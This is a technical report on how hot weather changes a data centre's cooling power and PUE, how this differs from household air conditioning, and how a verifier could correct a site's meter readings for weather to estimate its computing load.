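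Cooling equipment also tends to switch on in steps. Badakhshan and colleagues vary the number of chillers in operation, and Haggi and Morankar round cooling power up to whole blocks of equipment. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) uses a deadband, a range of temperatures within which the controls leave the equipment as it is. Two hours with the same weather and IT load can therefore have different meter readings, depending on which cooling equipment was already running.

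### Effects on the computers themselves

Hot weather can also change the IT load slightly. Transistors leak more current as they get warmer, so a hotter chip uses more electricity for the same computation. Server fans may also speed up. If a chip gets too hot, its controls lower its clock speed (throttling), which reduces both its power and the number of operations it performs per second.

These effects depend on conditions inside the building, which operators keep much steadier than the weather. *ETCInfer* (2026) cites a recommended room temperature of 27 °C from ASHRAE, an engineering society, and European Union guidance that allows up to 35 °C. It states that each server fan uses only a few watts, that fans cool less effectively in warmer air, and that a cooler room reduces throttling. Outdoor heat affects the chips mainly when the cooling system can't keep up, or when the operator lets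 the room or the cooling water get warmer to save electricity.

A submeter on the IT feed would count the extra leakage and fan power as IT load. If, for example, these raised the illustrative site's IT load by 2% in hot weather without any extra computation, the site's total power would rise by 2.5 MW, including the power needed to remove the additional heat. That increase is a fifth of the rise from the change in COP. Throttling would lower the submeter's reading.

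### What measurements show

Published measurements show that PUE rises in hot weather, but most don't isolate the effect of temperature. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on the energy used to train language models, reports measurements from an institutional data centre throughout 2020. On average, PUE was 7.3% higher in the hour of the day when it peaked than in the hour when it was lowest. This is a large change for a single day, given that the illustrative site's PUE rises by 10% between cool and hot weather.

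Some of that daily change may come from changes in the IT load, because fixed losses make up a larger share of the total when the load is low. If the illustrative site's IT load fell from 100 to 50 MW in cool weather, its PUE would rise from 1.205 to 1.285, or 6.6%, with no change in temperature. However, the daily changes at the institution's data centre were larger in summer than in winter, which suggests that weather caused at least part of them.

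Operators' figures also show the effect of cooling design. Ren and colleagues compare Google's quarterly PUE for 2025 at several sites. In Nevada, the dry-cooled site in Storey County had a sharper summer peak than the evaporatively cooled site in Henderson, even though Henderson is much hotter. They find a similar advantage for evaporative cooling in monthly figures from 2019 for two large data centres in Phoenix, Arizona. The buildings compared may also differ in age, equipment and IT load, and quarterly averages smooth out the hottest hours.

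Direct measurements of cooling power are more useful because they don't have to be separated from changes in IT load afterwards. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* uses data from Marconi100, a supercomputer at the Italian computing centre CINECA, to fit a model that relates cooling power to workload and outdoor temperature. The paper cautions that measurements from one facility reflect its workloads, equipment and cooling design, so a verifier couldn't simply apply the fitted values elsewhere.

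### What simulations add

Simulations provide more detail than the published measurements. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives PUE ranges for different types of data centre and cooling system. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) describes these as simulated annual values, derived from thermodynamic models and surveyed operating and climate conditions. An annual range can help a verifier judge whether a declared PUE is plausible, but it doesn't show how PUE differs between a cool day and a hot one.

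*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a model by Lei and Masanet to calculate the PUE of each type of cooling system at different combinations of dry-bulb temperature and humidity, then looks up the value for every hour of a typical year at a given location. The PUE of systems with free cooling ranges from 1.05 to 1.4 depending on conditions, so a data centre with an IT load of 100 MW would draw between 105 and 140 MW in total. The PUE of systems that rely entirely on compressors differs little from place to place.

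The same paper describes Lei and Masanet's model as empirically calibrated, which makes it better evidence than a formula that has not been checked against data. The model describes a type of cooling system in typical weather, so a particular site may differ. Lei and Masanet co-wrote the Berkeley Lab report, so the report's PUE ranges may not be an independent check on their model.

Ren and colleagues reproduce an hourly simulation of a highly efficient liquid-cooled AI data centre without evaporative cooling, in Virginia and Texas. The simulated annual PUE is below 1.05, but PUE often exceeds 1.15 during the hottest hours. For 100 MW of IT load, overhead is less than 5 MW on average but more than 15 MW when PUE exceeds 1.15. PUE stays high for 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. The efficient site in the table, whose cooling power rises by only 4 MW, therefore looks optimistic for dry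 cooling in a hot climate.

The total power use of older designs can also change moderately. Rahmani and colleagues modelled a data centre with 40,000 servers and the same pattern of use in a summer week and a winter week. The chiller plant used 56% more energy in the summer week, but the whole site used only 7.9% more, because the servers and most of the other equipment were unaffected.

### What load models assume

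Grid planners also need estimates of how data centres' power use responds to temperature, and several load models published in 2026 include this response. The models use assumed values for it, so their results aren't evidence of how strong it is.

Chaudhary and colleagues model cooling power as rising linearly with outdoor temperature. Cooling takes 35% of the site's rated power at 15 °C and changes by about 2.1% of that amount per degree. Bera, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration*, use the same slope, but the two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the second paper, cooling and other overhead range from 29.1% to 46.6% of rated power over a year in which the temperature varies between 0 and 24 °C. Bera and colleagues say they chose generic values from the literature instead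 of values for a specific site.

Those values look high for a modern AI data centre. With the IT load at its nominal 60% of rated power, they imply a PUE between 1.49 and 1.78, whereas Epoch AI uses 1.4 for frontier sites at peak operation. The slope is also steep, at 1.2 MW per degree for 100 MW of IT load, regardless of temperature. Rahmani and colleagues' chiller figures imply a smaller increase per degree, even above 35 °C.

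Chaudhary and colleagues represent free cooling by setting a minimum for cooling power, equal to 10% of its level at 15 °C. In their formula, cooling power falls to that minimum only at about −28 °C, far colder than the weather they simulate, so their model in effect has no free cooling.

Haggi and Morankar use a more realistic form, in which the COP falls as the temperature rises and the economiser reduces compressor use in cool weather. Their data are still synthetic, and they multiply the cooling power and other overhead by a common factor so that the total at high IT load matches a value they chose in advance. The model can produce a plausible seasonal pattern, but the size of the overhead is an input.

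Chaudhary and colleagues tested the computing part of their model using a simulated facility and measured power from servers. Their facility data covered only the IT load, so they couldn't test the cooling part and left validating it against metered cooling power to future work. They say that validating the model against a real site would require readings from the grid connection of an operating AI data centre, which a utility would have to make available.

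## Why household cooling responds to heat differently

A home air conditioner works on the same principle as a data centre's chiller, and its COP also falls in hot weather. The main difference is that much of a home's heat comes in from outdoors, so the air conditioner also has more heat to remove on a hot day. Nearly all of a data centre's heat comes from its computers, whatever the weather.

### The balance point

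Heat flows through a home's walls, windows and roof at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. Air that enters through leaks or ventilation brings in more heat. *Demand Response Management For Power Throttling Air Conditioning Loads* (2014) includes both of these heat sources in its model of an air-conditioned house, along with sunshine and the people inside. Appliances also give off heat.

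Suppose a home has its thermostat at 24 °C. It gains 0.3 kW of heat for every degree by which the outdoor temperature exceeds 24 °C, and another 1.5 kW from people, appliances and sun. At an outdoor temperature of T, its air conditioner uses:

cooling power = (0.3 × (T − 24) + 1.5) / COP

At 27 °C the home gains 2.4 kW of heat, and with a COP of 4 the air conditioner uses 0.6 kW. At 38 °C the heat gain is 5.7 kW and the COP has fallen to 3, so the air conditioner uses 1.9 kW.

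When it is cooler than 24 °C outdoors, heat leaks out of the home. At 19 °C the home loses 1.5 kW this way, the same amount it gains from people, appliances and sun. The home's balance point, the outdoor temperature above which it needs cooling, is therefore 19 °C.

A data centre has no balance point in any real weather. Suppose the walls and roof of the illustrative site let through 0.1 MW per degree of temperature difference. With 38 °C outdoors and 27 °C indoors, they would admit 1.1 MW, about 1% of the 100 MW of heat from the computers. The air outside would have to be 1,000 degrees colder than the air inside for the building to lose that 100 MW through its walls and roof.

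### Degree days

Cooling degree days combine how far the temperature rises above a chosen base with how long it stays there. Chen, Ban-Weiss and Sanders (2018), in *The role of household level electricity data in improving estimates*, calculate them from hourly temperatures:

degree days in one day = (sum over 24 hours of max(0, T − base)) / 24

Many simpler calculations use only the day's average temperature, which can give a different result. A day with 12 hours at 14 °C and 12 hours at 26 °C averages 20 °C, which gives 2 degree days above a base of 18 °C. The hourly formula gives 4, because hours below the base count as zero instead of offsetting the warm ones.

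The base temperature for degree days should be close to the building's balance point. A common American choice is 18.3 °C (65 °F), while JPMorganChase's *Feeling the Heat*, a study of electricity bills, uses 25 °C. A 30-day month that stays at 29 °C has 321 degree days with the first base and 120 with the second. With a base of 19 °C, the illustrative home's balance point, it has 300.

With the right base, degree days are a good measure of how much heat a home has to remove. Each degree day adds 7.2 kWh of heat to the illustrative home (0.3 kW for 24 hours), and removing it takes 1.8 kWh of electricity at a COP of 4. Over the month at 29 °C, that comes to 540 kWh of electricity. Degree days don't measure the heat a data centre has to remove, because little of it comes from outdoors.

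### Home and data centre side by side

The table compares the home with the illustrative site from the previous section. The home's other electricity use is an assumed 1 kW.

| | Home at 27 °C | Home at 38 °C | Data centre, cool | Data centre, hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat to remove | 2.4 kW | 5.7 kW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| COP | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Cooling power | 0.6 kW | 1.9 kW | 12.5 MW | 25 MW |
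| Other power | 1.0 kW | 1.0 kW | 108 MW | 108 MW |
| Total | 1.6 kW | 2.9 kW | 120.5 MW | 133 MW |

Heat triples the home's cooling power and doubles the data centre's. Total power rises by 81% in the home and 10% in the data centre. Comparing the home's cooling power with the data centre's total power would exaggerate the difference.

The data centre's figures also run from cool weather to hot, whereas the home's start at 27 °C, which is already warm. In cool weather the home would use no electricity for cooling. In the chiller figures from Rahmani and colleagues, the electricity needed to remove 100 MW of heat rises by 30% between the home's two temperatures, from about 26.6 MW at 27 °C to about 34.6 MW at 38 °C. If the site's other power use stays at 108 MW, its total rises by 6%.

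The home's COP falls by a similar proportion to the chiller plant's, and that alone would raise its cooling power by a third. The rest of the increase comes from the heat gain, which more than doubles.

### Weather and habits

A home's cooling use depends only partly on temperature. If clouds cut the example home's heat gain from the sun by 0.5 kW on the 27 °C day, its cooling power would fall by about a fifth.

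Humidity also raises electricity use, because an air conditioner condenses water out of the air and has to remove the heat this releases. *Assessing disparities in air conditioning operation across Southern California* (Ramos Aguilera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) associates a rise of 10 percentage points in relative humidity with about 2% more electricity use in hours when the air conditioning is on, and with the air conditioning staying on slightly longer.

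That effect is small. In *Investigating whether the inclusion of humid heat metrics improves estimates*, Peplinski, Kalmus and Sanders (2023) found that measures combining temperature and humidity explained household electricity use in the same region no better than air temperature alone. They call for similar work in more humid places. They also cite a study of US states which found that projections based only on air temperature could underestimate residential demand by 10–15%.

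People's habits change both the balance point and the amount of cooling. Raising the example home's thermostat to 26 °C moves its balance point to 21 °C and cuts cooling power by 25% on the 27 °C day, but only 11% on the 38 °C day. According to Quartz's *Nearly 90 percent of American homes are now using air conditioning*, more than 40% of homes run central air conditioning at one fixed setting, while 16% use a smart thermostat to adjust it. Other households turn the cooling off when they go out or to save money. In JPMorganChase's data for Houston, Los Angeles and Chicago, bills rose 43–55% more per degree day in the highest income group than in the lowest.

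A home without air conditioning hardly responds to heat, so a region's response depends on how many homes have it. *Nearly 90% of U.S. households used air conditioning in 2020* (2022), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that 93% of households in the South and 73% in the West used air conditioning, but only 49% in the mild marine climate of the Pacific coast, based on a survey of 18,496 households. These are the latest national figures, because EIA's *Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS)* (2026) schedules the air-conditioning results of the 2024 survey for spring 2027.

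*Air-conditioning adoption and electricity demand highlight climate change mitigation–adaptation tradeoffs* (Colelli, Wing and De Cian, 2023) estimates how air-conditioning ownership changes the effect of heat on peak electricity demand. In Europe, a day above 33 °C raises peak demand per person by 14% at the average ownership rate of about 20% of homes, and by 36% where 70% of homes have air conditioning. In India, the increase is 21% at the average ownership rate of 13%, and 49% at 70%.

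In extreme heat an air conditioner can saturate, meaning that it runs continuously and still can't remove all the heat. If the illustrative home's unit could remove at most 5 kW of heat, it would saturate at about 36 °C. On the 38 °C day it would use 1.7 kW of electricity instead of 1.9 kW, and the house would gradually get warmer. In a region with many undersized units, electricity use would therefore rise less per degree in a severe heatwave than in ordinary summer weather.

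### Measured household responses

Chen and colleagues measured the response directly with a year of hourly smart-meter readings from 1,245 homes across California in 2015–16. Above the balance point, the average home used 0.11 kW more for each degree of daily average temperature. The illustrative home is close to this average, since its cooling power rises by 1.3 kW over 11 degrees, or 0.12 kW per degree. The response varied widely, with 34% of homes below 0.05 kW per degree and 15% above 0.2. The balance point also varied considerably between homes, and its average was a daily mean of 17.1 °C. The homes belonged to people who had chosen to download an app for tracking their electricity use, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the sample represents California.

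Ramos Aguilera and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 138,992 air-conditioned homes in Southern California, over four years. They used an algorithm to infer from hourly meter readings when the cooling was on. On days with a maximum above about 23 °C, daytime hours of cooling rose steeply with temperature, reaching 4.5 hours at 35 °C, with another 2 hours at night. Above 35 °C, daytime hours rose more slowly.

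They suggest that by then many households had all the cooling they needed, were out during the day or were limiting the cost. It is less likely that air conditioners had reached full capacity, because the electricity used per hour of cooling kept rising almost in a straight line, which suggests most units could still work harder. Their study is a preprint, and the algorithm may have missed homes that used cooling only lightly.

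Household responses to heat vary greatly even within one state. *Targeting Customers for Demand Response Based on Big Data* (2014) examined 25,954 households in a hot zone of Northern California and 32,339 in a cool one. Most homes in the hot zone used more electricity as the temperature rose, while most in the cool zone barely responded. In Japan, *Electricity use is associated with residents’ vital data and lifestyles* found that the daily electricity use of homes, most of them in Fukuoka, rose linearly with the day's maximum temperature above 25 °C.

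EIA's *Monthly household site electricity cooling consumption in the United States* (2025) gives estimates for 2020, averaged over households that use electricity for cooling. The last column converts the July figure to average power.

| | January | April | July | Average power in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 kWh | 71 kWh | 580 kWh | 0.8 kW |
| Texas | 31 kWh | 187 kWh | 844 kWh | 1.1 kW |
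| Arizona | 2 kWh | 212 kWh | 1,077 kWh | 1.4 kW |
| Florida | 90 kWh | 326 kWh | 663 kWh | 0.9 kW |
| California | 4 kWh | 63 kWh | 299 kWh | 0.4 kW |

Nationally, household cooling used eight times as much electricity in July as in April. In Florida, where April is already warm, it only doubled over the same months. These averages include nights and mild days, so use on a hot afternoon is higher. *Mean Field Games in Nudge Systems for Societal Networks* (2015) reports that a group of fairly large homes in Austin, Texas, used an average of 34.8 kWh a day for air conditioning in summer 2013, equivalent to a constant 1.45 kW.

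Homes also respond more strongly than most other buildings. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hong Kong in which electricity use rose by 8.9% per degree in homes, 3.0% in commercial buildings and 2.0% in industry. The illustrative data centre's total electricity use rises by only about 0.5% per degree, based on the chiller figures from Rahmani and colleagues.

### Inferring a data centre's use from regional load

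This contrast matters to a verifier who cannot read the site's meter and sees only the total load of a region or substation. A region with two million homes like the illustrative one would draw 2.6 GW more on the 38 °C day than on the 27 °C day. That is about 200 times the 12.5 MW change in the data centre's total load between cool and hot weather.

To detect the data centre's 12.5 MW change in the regional total, the verifier would have to predict the increase in household demand to within 0.5%. The homes together use about 240 MW more for each degree the temperature rises, so an error of 0.05 degrees in the region's average temperature would shift the prediction by about as much as the data centre's change.

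Uncertainty about air-conditioner ownership causes larger errors. *Revealing spatial and temporal patterns of residential cooling in Southern California* estimated from smart-meter data that 79% of households in the region had air conditioning, whereas an earlier method had given 69%. The study had no direct records of ownership or use to show which estimate was more accurate. In a region of two million homes, a gap of 10 percentage points is 200,000 homes, which would add up to 260 MW on the hot day. The real discrepancy would probably be smaller, because the earlier method seems to have missed mainly small or rarely used units.

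ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists a record peak demand of 85,508 MW in its *Fact Sheet* (2025). The illustrative data centre's entire hot-weather load is 0.16% of that. Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026) reports that demand peaked at 83,700 MW in 2025 and that ERCOT expected about 92,200 MW in summer 2026. Data centres and other large customers were also using more electricity, so a higher peak doesn't show how much of the increase came from them and how much from hot weather.

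National sales figures are similarly limited because they don't show air conditioning separately from other household use, as BNN Bloomberg's *In hottest year ever US homes used a record amount of power* (2025) notes. They also group data centres with many other kinds of business in the commercial sector.

Household load is easier to remove from a substation's readings because a substation serves a smaller area. If it supplies the data centre and 20,000 homes, the homes add 26 MW on the hot day, about twice the data centre's change. A substation that supplies only the data centre has no household load to remove, so its meter is as useful as one at the site boundary.

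### Separating homes from the data centre

The most direct way to separate the data centre's load from household cooling is to subtract the sum of every other customer's meter readings from the regional total. Smart meters make this possible in principle, and a utility could supply the sum without revealing any one household's use. The verifier would also need to know the losses in the local wires. Losses of 5% on a 200 MW substation load, for example, would be 10 MW, nearly as much as the data centre's load changes between cool and hot weather.

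The verifier could meter a sample of homes instead, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose the increase on the hot day varies between homes with a standard deviation of 1.3 kW, equal to the average increase. The verifier would need readings from about 43,000 homes to bring the standard error of the total for two million homes down to 12.5 MW, which is still as large as the change in question. The sample would also need the right share of heavy users, since Jin and Sanders found in *Characterizing residential sector load curves from smart meter datasets* that the top 20% of 160,000 homes used about 40% of the electricity.

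Without customers' readings, the verifier would have to model electricity use in the rest of the region. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast Mid-Year Update* (2024) describes models that predict hourly load from the weather, the calendar, and the number of homes, businesses and industrial premises. Rooftop solar needs a separate model, because sunshine increases a home's need for cooling while the panels reduce the electricity it draws from the grid.

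Electric cars also complicate the measurement. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) projected that charging would peak at 636 MW in 2026, about 50 times the data centre's change. Grid batteries can also distort a total calculated from power generation. A researcher quoted by S&P Global said that batteries in Texas were charging more than they were discharging even when the grid reached its all-time peak in July 2026.

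The verifier could avoid most household cooling by comparing mild nights in spring or autumn, when homes need little cooling or heating. Two million homes using 1 kW each would still draw 2 GW, but a new 120 MW data centre would raise that by 6% every night. An extra 11 MW of computing equipment at an existing site would raise it by only about 0.6%, which ordinary growth in regional demand could easily hide. Even the 6% increase would show only that there was a steady new load, which could be a factory or a cold store, so the verifier would also need the utility's records of new connections.

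## Correcting a meter reading for weather

A meter at the site boundary records computing and cooling together, so a verifier has to separate them. Energy auditors have long faced a similar problem. When a building's owner insulates its walls and the next summer's bill is lower, auditors have to work out how much of the drop came from the insulation and how much from cooler weather. Their methods work well for homes, but a data centre is harder because the amount of cooling depends on the IT load, which is what the verifier is trying to find.

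### Methods developed for ordinary buildings

The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) is a widely used framework for checking energy savings. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, from the organisation that publishes the protocol, points out that nobody can measure savings directly, because they are energy that a building didn't use. Auditors calculate them by comparing two periods:

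savings = energy before − energy after ± adjustments

Routine adjustments account for things auditors expect to vary, such as the weather or a factory's output. Non-routine adjustments account for changes in things they expect to stay the same, such as the size of the building or the equipment in it. A verifier could use the same calculation to check whether a data centre uses more electricity than its adjusted baseline. Any excess might come from undeclared computing.

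The Princeton Scorekeeping Method (PRISM) is a well-known way to make the weather adjustment for homes. For a home with electric cooling and gas heating, its equation is:

electricity = a × days + b × cooling degree days above τ

Here a is the base load, the daily electricity use of everything except cooling. The slope b is the extra electricity per degree day, and τ is the home's balance point. The auditor needs only a year of bills and daily outdoor temperatures. Software tries many values of τ, finds the best-fitting a and b for each, and keeps the combination with the smallest total squared error. The auditor can then enter the degree days of an average year to estimate what the home would use in ordinary weather.

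The illustrative home from the previous section has a base load of 24 kWh a day, a slope of 1.8 kWh per degree day and a balance point of 19 °C. In a 30-day month at 29 °C it uses 1,260 kWh. If the next 30 days stay at 26 °C, the equation predicts 1,098 kWh, so a bill of 1,200 kWh would leave 102 kWh that the weather doesn't explain.

### A good total can hide a poor split

*Cooling-Only PRISM Analysis of Eleven College Station Homes* (Grifith, Reddy and Claridge) applied the method to a year of bills from new homes in Texas. Bills from three homes needed correcting first, because one family had been on holiday in July, another had guests at Christmas, and the utility had estimated a reading at the third instead of taking it. After these corrections, PRISM explained 92–99% of the variation in monthly electricity use.

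For seven of the homes, Grifith and colleagues also had direct measurements of the electricity used for cooling. PRISM's estimates of the balance point were mostly within a few degrees of the measured values, but its estimates of the base load were 41–134% too high. One home used 12.1 kWh a day for everything except cooling, whereas PRISM estimated 28.3 kWh. Some of the difference may be because the measurements covered only the summer, while PRISM estimates a year-round average.

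This error matters because a home's base load corresponds to a data centre's IT load and fixed losses. A verifier who fitted the same kind of equation to a data centre's readings could predict its total electricity use accurately and still be badly wrong about how much went to computing.

Fels, Rachlin and Socolow (1986), in *Seasonality of non-heating consumption and its effect on PRISM results*, identified one cause of such errors. They subtracted furnace submeter readings from whole-house readings and found that the homes' other energy use also peaked in winter. PRISM counted this extra winter use as heating without fitting the bills any worse, so the mistake could not be detected from the bills alone.

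Minehart and Meier (1994), in *Using synthetic data to explore the usefulness of prism's parameters*, reached a similar conclusion from simulated buildings. They advise against using the base load, slope or balance point to infer physical changes in a building in a mild climate. PRISM's estimate of total annual use is more robust.

### Models with a change point

PRISM's balance point is a change point, a temperature at which the slope of electricity use against temperature changes. Other change-point models allow a different slope on each side of the change point, or separate change points for heating and cooling. They can suit a data centre with an economiser, where cooling power stays almost constant until the compressors start.

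Suppose the illustrative site's economiser provides all the cooling up to 15 °C, and the site's power then rises steadily to its hot-weather value at 35 °C. With an IT load of 100 MW, its power in megawatts is:

P = 120.5 + 0.625 × max(0, T − 15)

The curve could fit a year of readings very closely if the IT load never changed, but a different load gives a different curve. At 50 MW, the first number would be 64.25 and the slope about 0.31. Using the model therefore requires the IT load, which is the figure the verifier is trying to find.

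### Accuracy tests

Berkeley Lab describes two common measures of how well such a model fits. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the variation in energy use that the model explains. CV(RMSE) is the typical size of the model's errors as a percentage of average energy use.

Low percentage errors are easy to achieve at a data centre because so much of its load is steady. Suppose the illustrative site draws 120.5 MW for half the year and 133 MW for the other half. A model that ignored the weather and always predicted the average, 126.75 MW, would be wrong by 6.25 MW every day. Its CV(RMSE) would be only 4.9%, an excellent result for an ordinary building, but its R² would be zero. A verifier should therefore judge the errors in megawatts of IT load, not as a percentage of the site's total.

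Auditors also calculate the uncertainty of the savings themselves. Power TakeOff, an energy-services company, states that both the IPMVP and Guideline 14, ASHRAE's corresponding guideline, accept an uncertainty of up to 50% of the savings. By that standard, an estimate of 8 MW of undeclared computing could be wrong by up to 4 MW either way. That is a weak basis for accusing an operator of breaking a rule, though it may be good enough for deciding whether insulation was worth the money.

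Guideline 14 was also written for a different purpose, which is to measure and verify savings from conservation projects (ASHRAE, 2025). It covers homes, commercial buildings and industrial sites, but excludes major industrial process loads. A large data centre's computers resemble such a load, since they use most of the site's electricity and their use depends on the work they do. An auditor can still use the guideline's statistics, but passing its tests wouldn't show that a model can recover the IT load.

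### Why the ENERGY STAR score leaves out climate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores buildings from 1 to 100 for energy efficiency under its ENERGY STAR programme. For most types of building, the calculation accounts for local weather. For example, according to ENERGY STAR, a building's predicted energy use is higher in a very hot year. The calculation for data centres does not account for weather.

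EPA's *ENERGY STAR Score for Data Centers in the United States* (2018) tested whether heating and cooling degree days, floor area, the number of racks and several other characteristics explained differences in PUE among 61 stand-alone data centres. Only annual IT energy had a statistically significant effect, with larger sites tending to have lower PUEs. EPA was initially surprised that climate had no significant effect, but concluded that heat from the computers dominates the cooling load.

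That is correct for the amount of heat, but cooling still uses more electricity in hot weather because the COP falls. In the measurements described earlier, PUE rose in summer at several sites. This contradicts EPA's FAQ *ENERGY STAR Rating for Data Centers*, which says that a typical data centre's energy use doesn't vary by month or season.

EPA's regression was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of this size. The sites' PUEs ranged from 1.36 to 3.60, and the published standard error implies a typical scatter of about 0.4 around the regression line. The illustrative site's PUE rises by 0.125 between cool and hot weather. If a hot climate raised annual PUE by that much at half of the 61 sites, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.1, so the effect could easily miss statistical significance. The real effect on annual PUE would probably be smaller,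 since even hot places have cool months.

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Data Center Infrastructure Rating Development Update* (2009) acknowledges that climate can affect energy use, but says the effect was too small to show up beside differences in IT energy, management and other factors. Leaving climate out is reasonable for a score that compares different data centres over a whole year. But a verifier follows one site from month to month, where design and management change little but the weather still varies.

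The data are also old. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Expands Efforts to Improve Energy Efficiency of U.S. Data Centers* says the score relies on a 2008 survey and announces plans for a new one. The 61 sites had an average PUE of 1.92. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average at 1.52 and reports that new, large facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower.

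### Why a fixed subtraction fails

The simplest weather correction would be to find how much a site's power rises in summer and subtract that rise from every summer reading. At the illustrative site with an IT load of 100 MW, the verifier would subtract the rise of 12.5 MW from the hot-weather reading of 133 MW to get the cool-weather reading of 120.5 MW.

Subtracting 12.5 MW from a hot-weather reading works only while the IT load stays at 100 MW. When IT equipment draws less power, the systems that support it use less energy too (U.S. Department of Energy training material, 2023). If the IT load falls to 50 MW, the site draws 64.25 MW in cool weather and 70.5 MW in hot weather, a difference of only 6.25 MW. Subtracting 12.5 MW from the hot-weather reading leaves 58 MW, which would correspond to an IT load of 44.4 MW in cool weather, so the verifier would miss 5.6 MW of computing.

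The error goes the other way when the IT load grows. At 150 MW, hot weather adds 18.75 MW, so subtracting 12.5 MW would leave 6.25 MW of cooling that the verifier could mistake for computing.

### Solving for the IT load

A better correction rearranges the equation for the site's total power, P = L + IT × (1 + 1/COP), where L is the fixed losses:

IT = (P − L) / (1 + 1/COP)

The illustrative site has fixed losses of 8 MW, and its COP is 8 in cool weather and 4 in hot weather. The formula gives the correct IT load for both readings:

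- Cool weather: (120.5 − 8) / 1.125 = 100 MW
- Hot weather: (133 − 8) / 1.25 = 100 MW

The correction also works at half load, where the hot-weather reading gives (70.5 − 8) / 1.25 = 50 MW. The verifier needs to know the COP and the fixed losses, but doesn't need to know the IT load in advance.

Suppose the verifier assumes a COP of 4 in hot weather when the true COP is 5. With an IT load of 100 MW, the site draws 128 MW, and the formula gives (128 − 8) / 1.25 = 96 MW, so the verifier misses 4 MW of computing. The table shows this case and several others, all with a true IT load of 100 MW.

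| True COP | Assumed COP | Meter reading | Estimated IT load | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 133 MW | 100 MW | None |
| 5 | 4 | 128 MW | 96 MW | −4 MW |
| 4 | 5 | 133 MW | 104.2 MW | +4.2 MW |
| 4 | 8 | 133 MW | 111.1 MW | +11.1 MW |

In the last row, the verifier has used the cool-weather COP in hot weather, which amounts to making no weather correction.

Errors in the COP matter less at an efficient site, where cooling is a smaller part of the total. At the efficient site described earlier, the hot-weather COP is 12.5. If the true COP were 25% higher, as in the example of 4 and 5, the estimate would be 1.5 MW too low. An error of 1 MW in the fixed losses changes the illustrative site's estimate by 0.8 MW in hot weather and 0.9 MW in cool weather.

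Using the average COP can also give the wrong IT load. If the COP is 8 for half of a day and 4 for the other half, its average is 6 and the average meter reading is 126.75 MW. Putting these averages into the formula gives an IT load of 101.8 MW, which is too high. The verifier can get the correct answer by averaging 1/COP instead, because cooling power depends on 1/COP, or by solving the equation separately for each hour.

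The COP can depend on the IT load as well as the weather, since chillers and pumps are more efficient at some loads than others. The verifier can start with a rough COP, calculate the IT load, look up the COP for that load and repeat until the result stops changing. This requires efficiency figures for a range of loads, which usually have to come from the operator.

The verifier's choice of COP should depend on what the estimate is for. EVO asks auditors to make conservative judgements so that they don't overstate savings. For a verifier who wants an upper limit on computing, the conservative choice is the highest plausible COP, because cooling then accounts for the least electricity. If the COP could be anywhere from 4 to 6, a reading of 128 MW means an IT load between 96 and 103 MW. A verifier who wants to avoid a false accusation should use the lower figure.

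### When computing follows the weather

To estimate the COP from meter readings, the verifier has to know how much of each change in power came from cooling. That is difficult if the IT load also changes with the weather. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different combinations of causes produce the same data, so the verifier can't distinguish them by collecting more data of the same kind.

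Suppose the operator reduces the illustrative site's IT load to 90 MW in hot weather, perhaps because the utility asks large customers to use less during heatwaves. The total becomes 8 + 90 × 1.25 = 120.5 MW, the same as in cool weather with an IT load of 100 MW. A regression would show no response to temperature. A verifier who concluded that the COP was 8 all year would estimate the summer IT load at 100 MW, which is 10 MW too high.

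If the operator raises the IT load to 110 MW every summer, the site will draw 145.5 MW in hot weather, 25 MW more than in cool weather. A regression would attribute the whole increase to temperature, so the correction would remove the extra 10 MW of computing along with the extra cooling. The model would fit well despite this error, as with the winter appliance use that Fels and colleagues studied.

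Computing can also rise and fall with the weather by coincidence. In the load model by Chaudhary and colleagues, users submit jobs at a rate that varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the season. Submissions peak in the afternoon, and the modelled daily temperature peaks at 15:00. At such a site, a regression on hourly readings would attribute some of the electricity used for afternoon computing to the heat. The problem should be smaller at a site that runs one large training job day and night for weeks.

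The operator controls many of the relevant settings. Dhakal and colleagues note that power caps on chips, workload scheduling and cooling controls change a data centre's demand, and that the utility may not know about these policies unless the operator shares its models and data. The same is true of an outside verifier. For example, if the operator supplies warmer chilled water after the baseline period, the COP rises, and a verifier who keeps using the old value would underestimate the computing.

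A controlled test can separate the two effects. On a hot day, the operator could switch off a block of equipment separately metered at 10 MW. Once the cooling has adjusted, the site's total should fall by 12.5 MW, of which 2.5 MW is cooling, giving a COP of 4. On a cool day, the same test should reduce the total by 11.25 MW, giving a COP of 8.

The test is sensitive to other changes at the site. If another load rose by 0.5 MW during the hot-day test, the total would fall by only 12 MW and the COP would appear to be 5. The verifier would need to repeat the test or switch off a larger block. The test also measures the effect of a change in load, which may differ from the average efficiency of the whole cooling system.

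### The data a defensible correction needs

Berkeley Lab (2020) sets out what evaluators in a California programme should document before they claim savings. They have to describe the baseline model, test its fit and estimate the uncertainty its errors cause. They also have to show how well the baseline period covers the range of conditions in which they use the model, and explain any non-routine adjustments. A verifier would need at least the same documentation, along with data on the cooling system.

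| Data | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Hourly power from the grid, generators and batteries | The reading has to include all the electricity the site uses |
| Hourly dry-bulb and wet-bulb temperature at the site | The COP depends on one or both, according to the type of cooling |
| Measured COP in different weather and at different IT loads | Assuming 4 instead of 5 hides 4 MW |
| Electrical losses at different IT loads | An error of 1 MW changes the estimate by 0.8–0.9 MW |
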